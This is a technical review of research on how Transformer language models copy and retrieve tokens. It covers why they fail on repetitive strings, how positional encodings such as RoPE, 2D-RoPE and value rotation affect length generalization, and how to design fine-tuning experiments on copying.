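If the tokens are uniformly random, the right-hand side is below $L^2/V^n$, which is about 0.8% for a string of 300 lowercase letters and *n* = 5. With each additional token of context, the model can handle strings √26 (about five) times as long at the same bound.

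The guarantee requires that no window repeats, but some repeats don't cause errors. When a window occurs twice, the second layer attends equally to both places, and the output is still correct if the same token follows in both. The model therefore copies the letters correctly from a source such as a a a a. The theorem doesn't cover whether the model stops in the right place, because it compares only the first *L* output tokens with the source.

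To test whether trained models copy by matching the last few tokens, Jelassi and colleagues drew random letter strings and, in each, overwrote one stretch of *n* letters with a copy of another. Different letters usually followed the two copies. The model's accuracy hardly changed when the duplicates were up to four letters long but fell from five letters onwards, as expected if it matches about five tokens. Its accuracy on ordinary random strings was also close to that of a perfect five-token lookup. The model used a positional encoding they had designed for their construction, in which some heads can attend only to the last few tokens. The five-token match length may therefore be typical of this design and not of Transformers in general.

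The paper's main purpose was to compare Transformers with state space models, which many researchers then saw as a more efficient alternative. A state space model compresses its input into a fixed-size memory, so it can't copy a random string that contains more information than the memory holds. In the experiments, Transformers learned to copy 300 letters with about a hundredth as many training examples as the best of these models needed.

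### What C-RASP[pos] predicts

For any fixed *n*, some strings contain repeated windows of that length. C-RASP[pos] allows a more general question, which is whether any method of a certain kind can copy all strings. It is a small programming language designed to capture what a Transformer can compute on inputs of any length. At each position of the input, a program can:

- check which token is there, or whether the position belongs to a regular pattern such as every third position
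- count the positions so far that meet some condition, either all of them or only those within a fixed distance
- add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false results

The language has no operation that fetches the token at a calculated position, which is what positional alignment would need. Matching is easy to write. In slightly simplified form, the program that Veitsman and colleagues give for retrieving a right neighbour needs two definitions:

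$$\text{Pair}_{xy}(i):\ \text{for some } j \le i,\ \text{token } y \text{ is at } j \text{ and token } x \text{ is at } j-1$$

$$\text{Next}_{y}(i):\ \text{for some } x,\ \text{token } x \text{ is at } i \text{ and } \text{Pair}_{xy}(i) \text{ is true}$$

In "d b a c # b", the only pair that starts with b is "b a", so the program outputs a. In "a b a c # a", the pairs "a b" and "a c" both exist, so the program gives two answers. A longer program could check windows of three or ten tokens, but any fixed window is too short for some strings.

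Six of the ten tasks have a program: retrieval with a unique query token, retrieval from the first occurrence, and unique copying, each in both directions (left and right for retrieval, forward and backward for copying). The other four tasks, which are retrieval from the last occurrence and non-unique copying in both directions, have no program.

The proof that non-unique copying has no C-RASP[pos] program comes from Huang and colleagues (2025), whose theory Veitsman and colleagues apply. Suppose one person holds the first half of the input and another holds the second half. For any task with a C-RASP[pos] program, the number of bits they have to exchange to solve it grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Copying an arbitrary string takes far more, since a random binary source of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 bits, while the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10. This argument doesn't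 apply to unique copying, because a source without repeats can't be longer than the vocabulary. The prediction for unique copying therefore covers only lengths up to the vocabulary size.

Retrieval from the last occurrence fails for a different reason. A program can count how often each token has followed the query token and can look back a fixed distance. It cannot use either operation to determine which token followed the query token most recently when any number of irrelevant tokens may come afterwards.

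### What is proved and what rests on experiment

Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a program, a Transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. The proof assumes an idealised form of training and covers models with absolute positional encodings or none. The converse, that models fail when no program exists, is supported by experiments and an informal argument rather than a proof. The argument is that a Transformer can copy every string up to a fixed length by memorising which positions belong together, but a longer limit requires a larger model or larger weights, and training tends to favour simpler solutions.

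The application to RoPE is also experimental. Veitsman and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. For each task, they tried 54 combinations of depth, number of heads, width and learning rate and, of those that were perfect on the training lengths, kept the one that did best on 51 to 100 tokens. With absolute encodings, the results matched the predictions for all ten tasks. This selection makes the failures more convincing, because even the best combination failed, but the successes may be less typical than they look.

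RoPE models trained directly on unique copying did not generalize perfectly, although the task has a program. Veitsman and colleagues then applied their RoPE retrieval models repeatedly, feeding each output token back in as the next query, and got correct copies at longer lengths. This shows that a RoPE Transformer can generalize on unique copying, but not that ordinary training on the task will produce one that does. The researchers leave open whether the imperfect generalization comes from RoPE itself or from a difficulty in training.

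On short strings, the results of pretrained models given only a prompt did not match the theory's predictions. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on 1,500 strings for each length from 10 to 50. The models copied forward almost perfectly even when tokens repeated, although this task has no program, but did poorly at retrieving from the first occurrence, which has one. All the models were also better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and at copying forward than backward, although the theory predicts no difference.

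These results don't contradict the theory, which concerns lengths beyond those in training. Web text probably contains many copied passages of 50 tokens, and nobody has measured how long the copied passages in these models' training data are. The theory therefore predicts that copying will fail at some length, but not at which length, and testing it on a pretrained model requires much longer strings.

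### Where the errors begin

For a longer test, Veitsman and colleagues used the shuffled Lorem Ipsum paragraphs described earlier, which are about 500 tokens long and contain many repeated sentences. They first checked their prompts on 500 passages of similar length from research papers posted in April 2025, too recent for the models to have memorised. Even the smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, copied every passage exactly.

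The models made mistakes on the Lorem Ipsum paragraphs. The researchers discarded outputs that were much longer or shorter than the source, then aligned each remaining copy with its source and marked the last correct token before each error. In all the models tested, this token was almost always ambiguous.

One source paragraph ended with "Non etincidunt dolorem tempora magnam." The model copied this sentence as far as "magnam" but then, instead of the full stop, wrote "velit neque." and the whole sentence again. "Magnam" had also appeared earlier in the paragraph, followed by "velit", and the model had apparently continued from that earlier occurrence. This added 14 tokens before it reached the end.

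The strength of this evidence depends on how common ambiguous tokens are. Fewer than half of the distinct tokens in a paragraph are ambiguous, but they probably fill well over half of the positions, because a token must occur at least twice to be ambiguous and frequent tokens are the most likely to have several continuations. Still, errors spread evenly over the text would begin after unambiguous tokens fairly often, and the observed errors hardly ever did. Comparing the error rate per occurrence for the two kinds of token would settle whether errors are more likely after ambiguous ones.

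Ambiguous single tokens can't fully explain the errors. The models perfectly copied 500-token passages from research papers, which also contain many ambiguous tokens, such as "the". In those passages, the preceding words or the sense of the sentence usually determine what comes next. In the Lorem Ipsum paragraphs, whole sentences repeat and the meaning doesn't help predict the next token. A more informative analysis would record, for each error, the longest sequence of tokens immediately before it that also appears elsewhere with a different next token. If the model matches about *n* tokens, errors should become common once that sequence reaches *n* tokens.

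### Binary strings and lists on frontier models

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested five commercial models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They used binary strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, with 50 strings in each of five length ranges. Some strings came from the recursive-flip generator, and in the others one symbol had a probability of 0.95. The models also had to rewrite lists of measurements in Python format, with 50 lists for each of four lengths. Accuracy fell with length on both tasks, often to well below 50%.

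Exact-copy accuracy falls with length even when the error rate per token is constant, so this decline alone doesn't show that repetition contributed to the errors. Wen and colleagues did not test these models on uniformly random binary strings for comparison.

Their other experiment separates the effect of repetition from that of length. It uses the 1,000-symbol strings of repeated blocks with random flips described earlier, and varies how regular they are while keeping the length, the two symbols and the prompt the same. At each of the four block lengths, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately as more of the blocks stayed intact, so repetition is the most likely cause.

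Even here, two different errors could produce the same score. With a flip probability of 0.02, a string contains about 20 irregular symbols in an otherwise regular pattern. A model may lose its place and write too many or too few blocks, or it may keep its place but write the regular symbol where the source has a flipped one. The second error comes from following the pattern instead of the source, not from matching the wrong occurrence. Aligning each output with its source would distinguish these errors.

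### Long runs of one letter

Guo and colleagues tested how well models copy strings of uniformly random letters, strings made of runs of repeated letters, and strings of a single repeated letter. They gave each model 50 strings of each kind at lengths of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 letters. They tested Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low and medium reasoning, and GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with medium reasoning. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long runs, either stopping early or writing far too much.

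When the source was 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. The limit for each answer was 20,000 tokens. If Qwen's tokenizer puts four b's in a token, as an OpenAI tokenizer does, the answer has about 19,996 tokens, so the model probably kept writing until the limit cut it off.

Qwen3.5 also returned empty answers for 69 of the 250 one-letter strings (28%), 43 of the 250 strings of runs (17%) and none of the 250 random strings, 112 in total. Guo and colleagues count an empty answer as a failed copy. Empty answers clearly depend on repetition, but they don't show that the model lost its place, since it hadn't written anything yet. Tests of this kind should report them separately.

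All these results are from models available in mid-2026, and later models may do better.

### Could something other than repetition cause the failures?

Wen and colleagues chose symbols that are one token each, so their results can't be explained by the tokenizer merging characters. Guo and colleagues used plain letters, which tokenizers merge differently in random strings than in long runs. Merging might explain a copy that is two letters short, but it could hardly explain one that is more than 250 times too long.

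All three studies have some protection against a badly worded prompt. Veitsman and colleagues validated their prompt on research papers, Wen and colleagues used ten different wordings for the lists, and Guo and colleagues' prompt worked for random strings. But a model might treat a long run of one letter as a typing error or a malfunction, and a test on random strings wouldn't reveal this.

The output limits left enough room for the copy itself. The longest binary strings had 4,095 symbols, and the lowest limit on the recursive-flip strings was 8,192 tokens. Guo and colleagues allowed 20,000 tokens for at most 3,000 letters. However, some services count hidden reasoning towards the limit, so long reasoning could still cut an answer short. Wen and colleagues report that every request received a valid response, but an answer that reaches the limit may also count as valid.

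Writing exactly 300 b's is hard for a model that can't keep count, even if it has a source to copy. The model might also not try to count and just write "a lot of b's". None of the studies tests these explanations directly. Either could explain the errors on one-letter strings, but they don't easily explain the Lorem Ipsum errors, which occur in the middle of varied text.

Small models trained from scratch avoid most of these problems, since they have one token per letter, a fixed input format and no instructions to misread. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models with RoPE on strings of up to 2,000 letters, including many repetitive ones. At 1,993 letters, the models copied 97% of random strings, 81% of strings made of runs of the same letter and 26% of one-letter strings, though the last figure varied greatly between the three training runs. Repetition can therefore cause failures that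 don't come from the tokenizer or the prompt, even at lengths the model has trained on.

Guo and colleagues tested another small model on strings of 2,000 letters, scoring letter accuracy and stopping separately. On one-letter strings, it got every letter right but never stopped in the right place, which they compare to the overruns of the large models. It also got 99% of the letters right in strings of runs, but only 5% in random strings. A model that only repeated the previous letter would score almost the same, at about 100%, 99% and 4%. This model had probably not learned to copy at all, so its failure to stop is weak evidence about models that copy random strings well.

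### What to vary

A tester can check each explanation by changing one thing and keeping the source as similar as possible:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged tokens | Put spaces between the letters, or use symbols that are one token each | The errors disappear |
| Length alone | Use random strings with the same number of tokens | Random strings fail as often as repetitive ones |
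| Prompt wording | Try several wordings, and state that the repetition is intentional | Accuracy on the same strings changes with the wording |
| Output limit | Double the limit and record why each answer ended | Answers that were too short become correct |
| Random sampling | Send the same string several times | Some answers are correct and others are not |
| Trouble counting | Ask for 300 b's without giving a source | The answers are wrong by similar amounts |
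| Following the pattern | Compare the errors with the positions of irregular symbols | The length is right, but irregular symbols are missing |

These comparisons can rule out other causes, but they don't directly test whether ambiguous context causes the failure. A direct test could replace every tenth letter in a run of 300 b's with a random letter other than b. The length stays the same and most of the string is still b's, but a window of about 30 letters now contains three random letters and is usually unique. If the model matches windows of that length, it should copy the new string much better than the original. Placing the random letters further apart, at every twentieth or fiftieth position, would then show roughly how much context the model uses.

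## Choosing a positional encoding: what alignment by position requires

No fixed amount of local context is enough to copy every string, so a model that copies repetitive sources reliably has to align positions. How hard this is to learn depends on the positional encoding.

### Measuring from a marker

In forward copying, the token to copy is *L* places back, where *L* is the length of the source. An attention head can't learn this distance directly, because *L* differs between inputs and neither of the two vectors the head compares contains *L*.

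A model can get around this by measuring two other distances. Take the input "> d b a c # d b a", where > marks the start of the source. The last a is three places after #, so the next letter to copy is the fourth, which is c, four places after >. This works for any *L*, but it takes two steps. Every position must first store its distance from the most recent marker, and a head must then find the source position whose stored distance is one higher. The induction circuit also takes two steps, but its first layer stores the preceding token instead of a distance.

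### One layer is too few, two are enough

Wen and colleagues state that no one-layer Transformer with a shift-invariant encoding can copy every binary string of up to five tokens. An encoding is shift-invariant if the attention score depends only on the two tokens and the distance between them. RoPE, ALiBi (which subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance) and NoPE (no positional encoding) all have this property.

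In a single layer, how much each earlier token contributes to the prediction depends on its distance from the current position. With one separator, the target in a five-token source is five places back, and the token three places back should have no influence. In a three-token source, the target is three places back, and the token five places back may be one the model has already copied. The head would have to favour the more distant token for the five-token source and the nearer one for the three-token source. The markers can shift the prediction, but they can't change the relative weight of these two tokens.

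The published proof has a gap. It compares the sources 100 and 001 at the third token and assumes the two inputs differ only at two source positions, but the tokens already copied, 10 and 00, differ too. The exact limit of five is therefore less certain than the general point. The theorem also covers only a single attention head without a feed-forward network.

For two layers, Wen and colleagues construct a RoPE model that copies every binary string up to a chosen maximum length. Two markers stand before the source and two before the copy. In the first layer, each source position divides its attention between the two markers before the source. One marker's score is constant and the other's rises slowly with its distance *i*, so the ratio of the two attention weights is

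$$e^{\sin(\beta i)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\pi}{4 L_{\max}}$$

This ratio encodes the distance. Positions in the copy encode distance in the same way using the markers before the copy, but measure from the marker one place further back. After *k* output tokens, the current position therefore has the same ratio as source token *k* + 1. A second-layer head attends to the source position with the matching ratio and copies its token.

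Neighbouring positions differ only slightly. With a maximum length of 100, source token 40 gives 57.66% of its attention to the marker with the rising score, and source token 41 gives it 57.85%. The second layer must amplify this difference until most of its attention goes to the right token, so longer sources need larger weights. If the weights have overall size (norm) ρ, the construction works up to a length of ρ²/(1000 ln ρ). A norm just above 10,000 is enough for about 10,900 tokens.

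Multi-layer RoPE models can represent positional copying, and Wen and colleagues conclude that training steers them away from it. This conclusion applies only up to a maximum length fixed in advance, so it doesn't contradict the C-RASP[pos] prediction about unlimited lengths. The construction uses a rotation frequency chosen for that maximum and leaves RoPE out of the second layer. With standard frequencies, the solution might be harder to represent as well as harder to learn. It is still unknown why models don't learn it in training.

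### A positional method tied to the training length

The two-layer RoPE model described earlier, whose first-layer heads attend partly to the markers and partly along diagonals, may have learned a rough version of the first step. When Wen and colleagues tested it on sources longer than any in training, its attention to the markers became patchy once the copy passed the training length, and eventually broke down. The model seems to have learned to measure distances only over the range it trained on.

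The evidence that the diagonals reflect context matching is weaker. A diagonal means that a head attends a fixed number of places back, which a purely positional head also does. In the first layer, each vector contains only its own token, so no head there can compare stretches of several tokens. A first-layer head with a diagonal pattern more likely collects recent tokens for the second layer to match. The second layer does attend to wrong tokens at regular intervals. It may be confusing similar stretches, but RoPE's rotations also repeat at regular distances and could produce the same pattern. Conflict items or ablation would distinguish these explanations.

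### When another repeat changes nothing

A model can also miscount the letters in a long run of the same letter. Guo and colleagues prove this for some encodings, using the fact that computers round numbers.

An attention head computes its weighted average from two running sums, one of the weights and one of the weighted values. In a run of a's, each additional a adds a fixed amount to each sum. With exact arithmetic, the length of the run would always affect the average. A head that gives equal weight to the separator and to 300 copied a's puts 1/301 of its attention on the separator, and one more a changes this to 1/302. With rounding, the sums eventually stop growing. For example, the 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits. A sum that grows by 1 at a time stops at 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it down to 256.

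The proof extends this from a single sum to a whole model:

1. A format with *p* bits has at most $2^p$ different values. A sum that repeatedly grows by the same amount must therefore stop changing after at most $2^p$ additions.
2. All the a's enter the first layer with the same vector. For an a far into the run, the earlier tokens fall into three groups: everything up to the first few a's, a long middle stretch of a's, and the a's close by. Making the run longer only lengthens the middle stretch.
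3. Once the middle stretch has $2^p$ tokens, the sums no longer change, and neither does the head's output. From some point on, all the a's leave the first layer with the same vector.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. If $n_\ell$ is the distance beyond which the positional penalty in layer *ℓ* stays constant, the model makes the same prediction after every run of at least

$$\kappa = \sum_{\ell} \left(n_\ell + 2^p\right)$$

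repeats. Now let the source consist of *L* a's, with *L* greater than κ. After *L* − 1 output letters the model should write another a, and after *L* it should stop, but it makes the same prediction in both cases. It must either make a mistake before the copy is complete or carry on writing a's. A wider model has the same problem.

The argument assumes that the computer adds the terms from left to right and rounds after every addition. It also requires that position affect the attention score only through a penalty that becomes constant beyond some distance. NoPE meets this condition. So does ALiBi if the software computes each penalty by adding a fixed amount to the previous one, because rounding eventually stops the penalty from growing. Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some heads to the last few tokens, also meets it. Jelassi and colleagues used this encoding for copying by short context. The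 proof does not cover RoPE, or ALiBi when the software computes the penalty by multiplying the distance by a constant.

The guaranteed threshold for a six-layer NoPE model with 16-bit numbers is also very high, at 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 repeats, whereas the small models in the same study fail at 2,000. Sums can stop changing well before the guaranteed threshold, as the bfloat16 example shows, but the theorem doesn't establish that this rounding caused the observed errors.

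### How the standard encodings compare

Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models with five encodings on the mixture of strings described earlier, with sources of up to 2,000 letters. The fifth encoding, sinusoidal, adds a fixed pattern of waves to the token vectors. The table gives exact-copy accuracy on sources just under the 2,000-letter limit, averaged over three training runs. The last row shows results for a two-layer model of half the width that uses value rotation, explained below.

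| Encoding | Random strings | Runs of letters | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Value rotation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On random strings, four of the five standard encodings have similar accuracy, but on runs of a repeated token their accuracies range from 1% to 93%. Hard-ALiBi's results fit its design, since its short attention windows help a model match local context but not find its place in a long run. The differences in the last column are less reliable. RoPE's accuracy there has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three trials, so its lead over ALiBi may be due to chance.

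The value-rotation models also trained longer, for 148,000 to 158,000 updates. The standard models stopped after 81,000 to 145,000 updates, when their loss no longer improved, but some of them might have improved with more training.

### Giving source and copy the same columns

If the varying distance is the obstacle, an encoding that makes it constant should remove the problem. Wen and colleagues tested this with 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero:

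| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | > | d | b | a | c | line break |
| Row 1 | > | d | b | a | | |

The current token, a, is in row 1 and column 3, and the token to copy is one row up and one column to the right. This offset is the same at every step and for every source length. From the final c, the offset lands on the line break, which the model can use as a signal to stop. Half of each head's query and key dimensions rotate with the row and half with the column, so a head can attend to this offset without using the tokens' identities.

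One layer is now enough to copy. Wen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the best one-layer solution for strings of length up to *L* can copy strings up to a length polynomial in *L*, but they don't prove that training will find this solution.

The researchers trained models on imbalanced binary strings of 1 to 100 tokens, with eight runs for each encoding. One-layer 2D-RoPE models copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the training length, and 12-layer models did so at up to 100 times. Models with RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE or a hybrid of RoPE and NoPE did not generalize reliably beyond 100 tokens. Language models pretrained with 2D-RoPE and then fine-tuned on copying have a similar advantage.

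The deeper models generalized less far. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, found a milder version of this effect in addition, where six-layer models did slightly worse on long numbers than models with one to five layers. They suspect that deeper models can learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths. The deeper models here may have done the same, but the 12-layer 2D-RoPE models also trained for fewer steps than the one-layer models (10,000 versus 60,000).

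Position coupling is an earlier form of the same idea, in which the experimenter gives each source token and its copy the same position number. During training, the numbering starts at a random value so that the model also sees high numbers. A one-layer model trained on sources of 1 to 40 tokens copied sources of up to 300 tokens almost perfectly. Models with NoPE, or with ordinary absolute positions starting at a random value, failed.

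The best evidence that the columns make the difference comes from removing them. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break with an asterisk, source and copy shared one row, and 2D-RoPE lost most or all of its length generalization. They then let the model learn its own coordinates. In this version, Auto-2D-RoPE, each layer computes two numbers between 0 and 1, *u* and *v*, from every token's vector and updates the position as follows:

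$$\text{column} \leftarrow u \cdot \text{column} + v, \qquad \text{row} \leftarrow \text{row} + (1 - u)$$

The next token moves one column to the right if both numbers are close to 1, and starts a new row if both are close to 0. Models using this rule generalized to longer sources even with the asterisk.

### Writing the distance into the values

Guo and colleagues diagnose the problem differently. In a source of identical letters, every letter has the same value vector, so moving attention from one letter to another doesn't change the head's output. Position can affect the output only through the share of attention that goes to the markers. RoPE has this limitation because it rotates queries and keys but not values.

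Their remedy is to rotate the values as well. Let *R* be a rotation by 1/*q* of a full turn. The head turns the value at position *j* back by *j* steps, takes the weighted average, and turns the result forward by *t* steps, where *t* is the current position:

$$\text{output}_t = R^{t} \sum_{j} A_{tj}\, R^{-j} v_j$$

If all the attention goes to a marker at position *m*, the output is the marker's value rotated by *t* − *m* steps. This encodes the distance from the marker to position *t*, but only modulo *q*, because *q* steps make a full turn. Value rotation also has uses outside copying. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) combined it with RoPE in GPT-2 models of 124 and 354 million parameters and improved in-context learning and long-context retrieval.

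One short period can't distinguish many positions, but several together can. The copying model has four heads in its first layer, with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the four remainders are different for every distance up to 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. Suppose the model has copied 1,000 letters and needs letter 1,001:

| Period | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 1,000 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
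| Remainder of 1,001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder of 6,006 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets from the first row to the second by rotating each of the four vectors by one step. The second layer then attends to the source position with the same remainders. The marker at the end of the source has distance *L* + 1, so the model attends to it by the same rule after the last letter, and stops. Letters 1,001 and 6,006 have the same remainders because they are 5,005 places apart.

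In the construction that Guo and colleagues analyse, a source position that differs from the target by *x* places has the score

$$\sum_{q} \left[\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x}{q}\right) - 1\right]$$

This score is zero if all the remainders match and negative otherwise. With these four periods, it is about −1.34 for a neighbouring letter. The hardest positions to rule out are 1,925 places away, where only the remainder for 13 differs, and by a single step. Their score is still −0.11, which is a much clearer difference than the one between neighbours in the two-layer RoPE construction. The method therefore works with very low-precision numbers, and the experiments simulated 8-bit precision in part of the model.

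All three training runs copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters, the training limit. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, average accuracy was 98.0% on random strings, 99.6% on runs and 99.8% on one-letter strings. At 5,008 letters, the first length tested above 5,005, average accuracy fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on runs.

At 5,008 letters, two of the models still copied 73% and 91% of one-letter strings, while the third copied 3%. In these strings, the only harmful confusion is between a letter and the end marker, because mistaking one a for another doesn't change the copy. The 25% success rate on runs is harder to explain. A model that used only remainders would succeed only if the first and last letters matched, which happens about 4% of the time. A tendency to repeat the current letter may sometimes break the tie.

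In a control experiment, Guo and colleagues applied the same four rotations to the queries and keys instead of the values. The resulting model, mentioned earlier, wrote every letter of a one-letter string but never stopped in the right place. It copied no 2,000-letter string exactly, even after 195,000 updates. Its loss was still on a plateau when training ended, so longer training might have changed the outcome. The control shows that rotating the values made the task much easier to learn in this setup, but not that position has to enter through the values, since 2D-RoPE rotates only queries and keys.

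### How the encoding changes the meaning of a test

The encodings leave different amounts of work to training:

| Encoding | What it provides | What the model still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | Only the restriction to earlier tokens | How to measure distances, and how to match them |
| RoPE, ALiBi | The distance between two tokens | How to store each token's distance from its marker, and how to match these distances |
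| Value rotation | A way to write a distance into a vector | To attend to the markers, and to match the stored distances |
| 2D-RoPE | Row and column differences | To attend to one fixed offset |
| Position coupling | Matching numbers for source and copy | To attend to the next number |

A RoPE model that fails on repetitive strings has failed to learn something that a two-layer Transformer can represent, at least up to a given length. When a position-coupled model succeeds, the experimenter has already supplied most of the solution. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes a task in which the right position numbers depend on the contents of the input, so the model has to predict them along with the tokens. This is a harder test of whether the model can align positions by itself.

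With 2D-RoPE, the alignment comes from the layout of the prompt. The token to copy is three rows up if the source has three lines and five rows up if it has five, so the distance again depends on the input. Success on single-line sources is therefore weak evidence that a model can copy a paragraph or a program. Testing sources with different numbers of lines would show how far the ability extends.

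The choice of encoding also affects two of the checks described earlier. A one-layer model that copies well normally suggests that the training data allow a shortcut, but with 2D-RoPE or position coupling, a single layer can align positions without one. The prefix-matching score also becomes ambiguous. If each repeat of a random block is on its own line, a head that attends to the next column in the row above gets a high score without matching any tokens. Putting all the repeats on one line would distinguish this head from one that matches tokens.

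The drop in accuracy just past 5,005 letters is better evidence of the model's method than its high accuracy on shorter strings, because that length follows from the four periods and is unrelated to the training limit of 2,000. Replacing the period 13 with 17 would be a simple further test. If the model relies on remainders, its accuracy on random strings should then stay high up to about 6,545 letters.

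## Fine-tuning a pretrained model on copying: design and results

A pretrained language model has seen many copied passages before it is fine-tuned on copying. If fine-tuning improves its accuracy, the model may have learned a new rule or become more reliable at using one it already had. Whether an experiment can distinguish these explanations depends largely on its baseline and controls.

### Measuring the untouched model

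The baseline should use several prompts, because one badly worded prompt can hide an ability the model already has. Veitsman and colleagues tried 20 templates on each retrieval task, with different instructions, separators and lengths of worked examples. Retrieval accuracy varied a lot between templates. It was usually highest when the prompt stated the rule in mathematical notation and explained an example, and lowest when the prompt contained only input-output pairs. Forward copying worked well even without instructions.

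A score near zero doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, because the baseline is only a lower bound on what it can do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical when judged only by how a model responds to prompts.

Veitsman and colleagues prompted Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. At every length tested, the models copied and retrieved forward better than backward. The gap was smaller, but still present, in the larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. It also remained when the prompt contained only input-output pairs, so words such as "right" and "forward" can't explain it. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives models more practice at finding what followed a token than what preceded it.

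The gap reappeared in a more practical task using Git commits, which are saved changes to software, each with its own identifying code. The researchers generated lists of 10 to 25 commits, newest first, and asked the models to write out every line, either in the same order, to undo the changes, or in reverse, to apply them to another branch. The Llama models reproduced the original order almost perfectly but were less accurate in reverse. The Qwen models scored 10% or less even on lists of five commits, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

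Reversing a list of lines changes the order of the lines but keeps the tokens within each line in forward order, so the task differs slightly from copying backward token by token. After finishing one line, the model has to jump to the start of the line above it. An anti-induction head applied to the first token of the finished line would instead find the end of the line above. The result shows that the difficulty with reverse order extends beyond strings of single letters, but it does not show that both tasks rely on the same mechanism.

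### Loss, lengths and position numbers

During fine-tuning, the loss should cover only the answer. The tokens of a random source are unpredictable, so including them adds noise and trains the model on the source's statistics. Suppose a retrieval example has 99 random characters drawn from 62 letters and digits, followed by a one-token answer. Each random character has an expected loss of at least ln 62, or about 4.13. If the model goes from guessing the answer to always getting it right, the average loss over the whole example falls only from 4.13 to 4.09.

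Veitsman et al. and Wen et al. both computed the loss only on the output. In a copying task, the output should include the end marker, because otherwise the model isn't trained on when to stop.

Source lengths should vary, as in training from scratch. Veitsman and colleagues drew total lengths uniformly between the length of the shortest valid example and 100 tokens, so their copying sources could be up to about 50 tokens long. Wen and colleagues used sources of up to about 1,000 tokens.

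Testing unique copying on a source of 100 tokens requires at least 100 distinct symbols, which is more than the 62 letters and digits. Every symbol used in the test should also appear in training, because errors on longer sources may otherwise come from unfamiliar symbols.

Models with learned absolute encodings also need the random position shifts described earlier. With a shift of 60, for instance, a 100-token example occupies positions 61 to 160. GPT-2 had already learned 1,024 positions in pretraining, so here the shift mainly prevents fine-tuning from tying the copying rule to the first 100 positions.

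The shift has no effect on RoPE, which depends only on the distance between tokens. When the source is longer, the model must still retrieve tokens from distances that never occurred in fine-tuning. For their small RoPE models trained from scratch, Veitsman and colleagues instead used linear scaling with a factor of 32, which shrinks the encoded distances.

### Held-out tests, controls and seeds

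The test set should include sources longer than those in the training set and, separately, sources of the same length from a different distribution. If length and distribution change together, a drop in accuracy could come from either.

A test input can exceed the longest input in fine-tuning, the longest in pretraining, or both. Veitsman and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 101 to 200 tokens, beyond the fine-tuning range but well within the 1,024 tokens of pretraining. Wen and colleagues pretrained their models on sequences of up to 2K tokens, which a 1K source and its copy already fill. A 2K source and its copy need about 4K tokens, so a failure there may come from copying or from a more general problem with long inputs. Fine-tuning on sources of up to 250 tokens and testing at 500 and 1,000 would separate these causes.

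Neither study trained its large models from random weights on the same examples, which would have shown what pretraining contributes. Veitsman and colleagues did train models from scratch, but these had two or four layers, while the GPT-2 they fine-tuned has 48. The small models also trained on shorter inputs, saw new examples at every step instead of a fixed set, and had a loss on the whole sequence. It is still informative that they failed on the same tasks as the fine-tuned GPT-2 despite these differences, but this doesn't measure the effect of pretraining.

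The from-scratch control needs enough training for a fair comparison. A model with 1.5 billion randomly initialized weights may learn nothing from 50,000 examples at a learning rate chosen for fine-tuning. The control should have its own learning rate and train until it performs as well as the fine-tuned model at the training lengths. Comparing the two models on longer inputs then shows whether pretraining changed how the model generalizes.

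The results should include failed runs here too. Veitsman and colleagues reported accuracy only for seeds whose training loss converged to zero. This is a reasonable way to test how models that have learned the training examples handle longer ones, but it doesn't show how often fine-tuning works. If four of eight runs converge and those four models copy every longer string correctly, the reported accuracy is 100%, even if the other four can't copy at all.

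The random seed also determines less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. All of Veitsman and colleagues' runs started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changed only the order of the examples and the position shifts. Cai, Lee and colleagues (*Extrapolation by Association*, 2025) trained small models from scratch on the same data with five different sets of initial weights. On several tasks, some of these models generalized to longer inputs and others did not. Wen and colleagues saw similar variation between their from-scratch runs, but they don't report how many seeds they used for fine-tuning.

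### GPT-2 after fine-tuning

Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 separately on each of the ten retrieval and copying tasks, with one token per character. Each copying task had 50,000 training examples, and the model was trained on each example 15 times. Training loss reached zero on all ten tasks, so the model could fit every task at the training lengths.

At 101 to 200 tokens, accuracy stayed at 100% on the six tasks that have a program in the language C-RASP[pos] and fell on the four that don't, as predicted. The gap between forward and backward largely disappeared.

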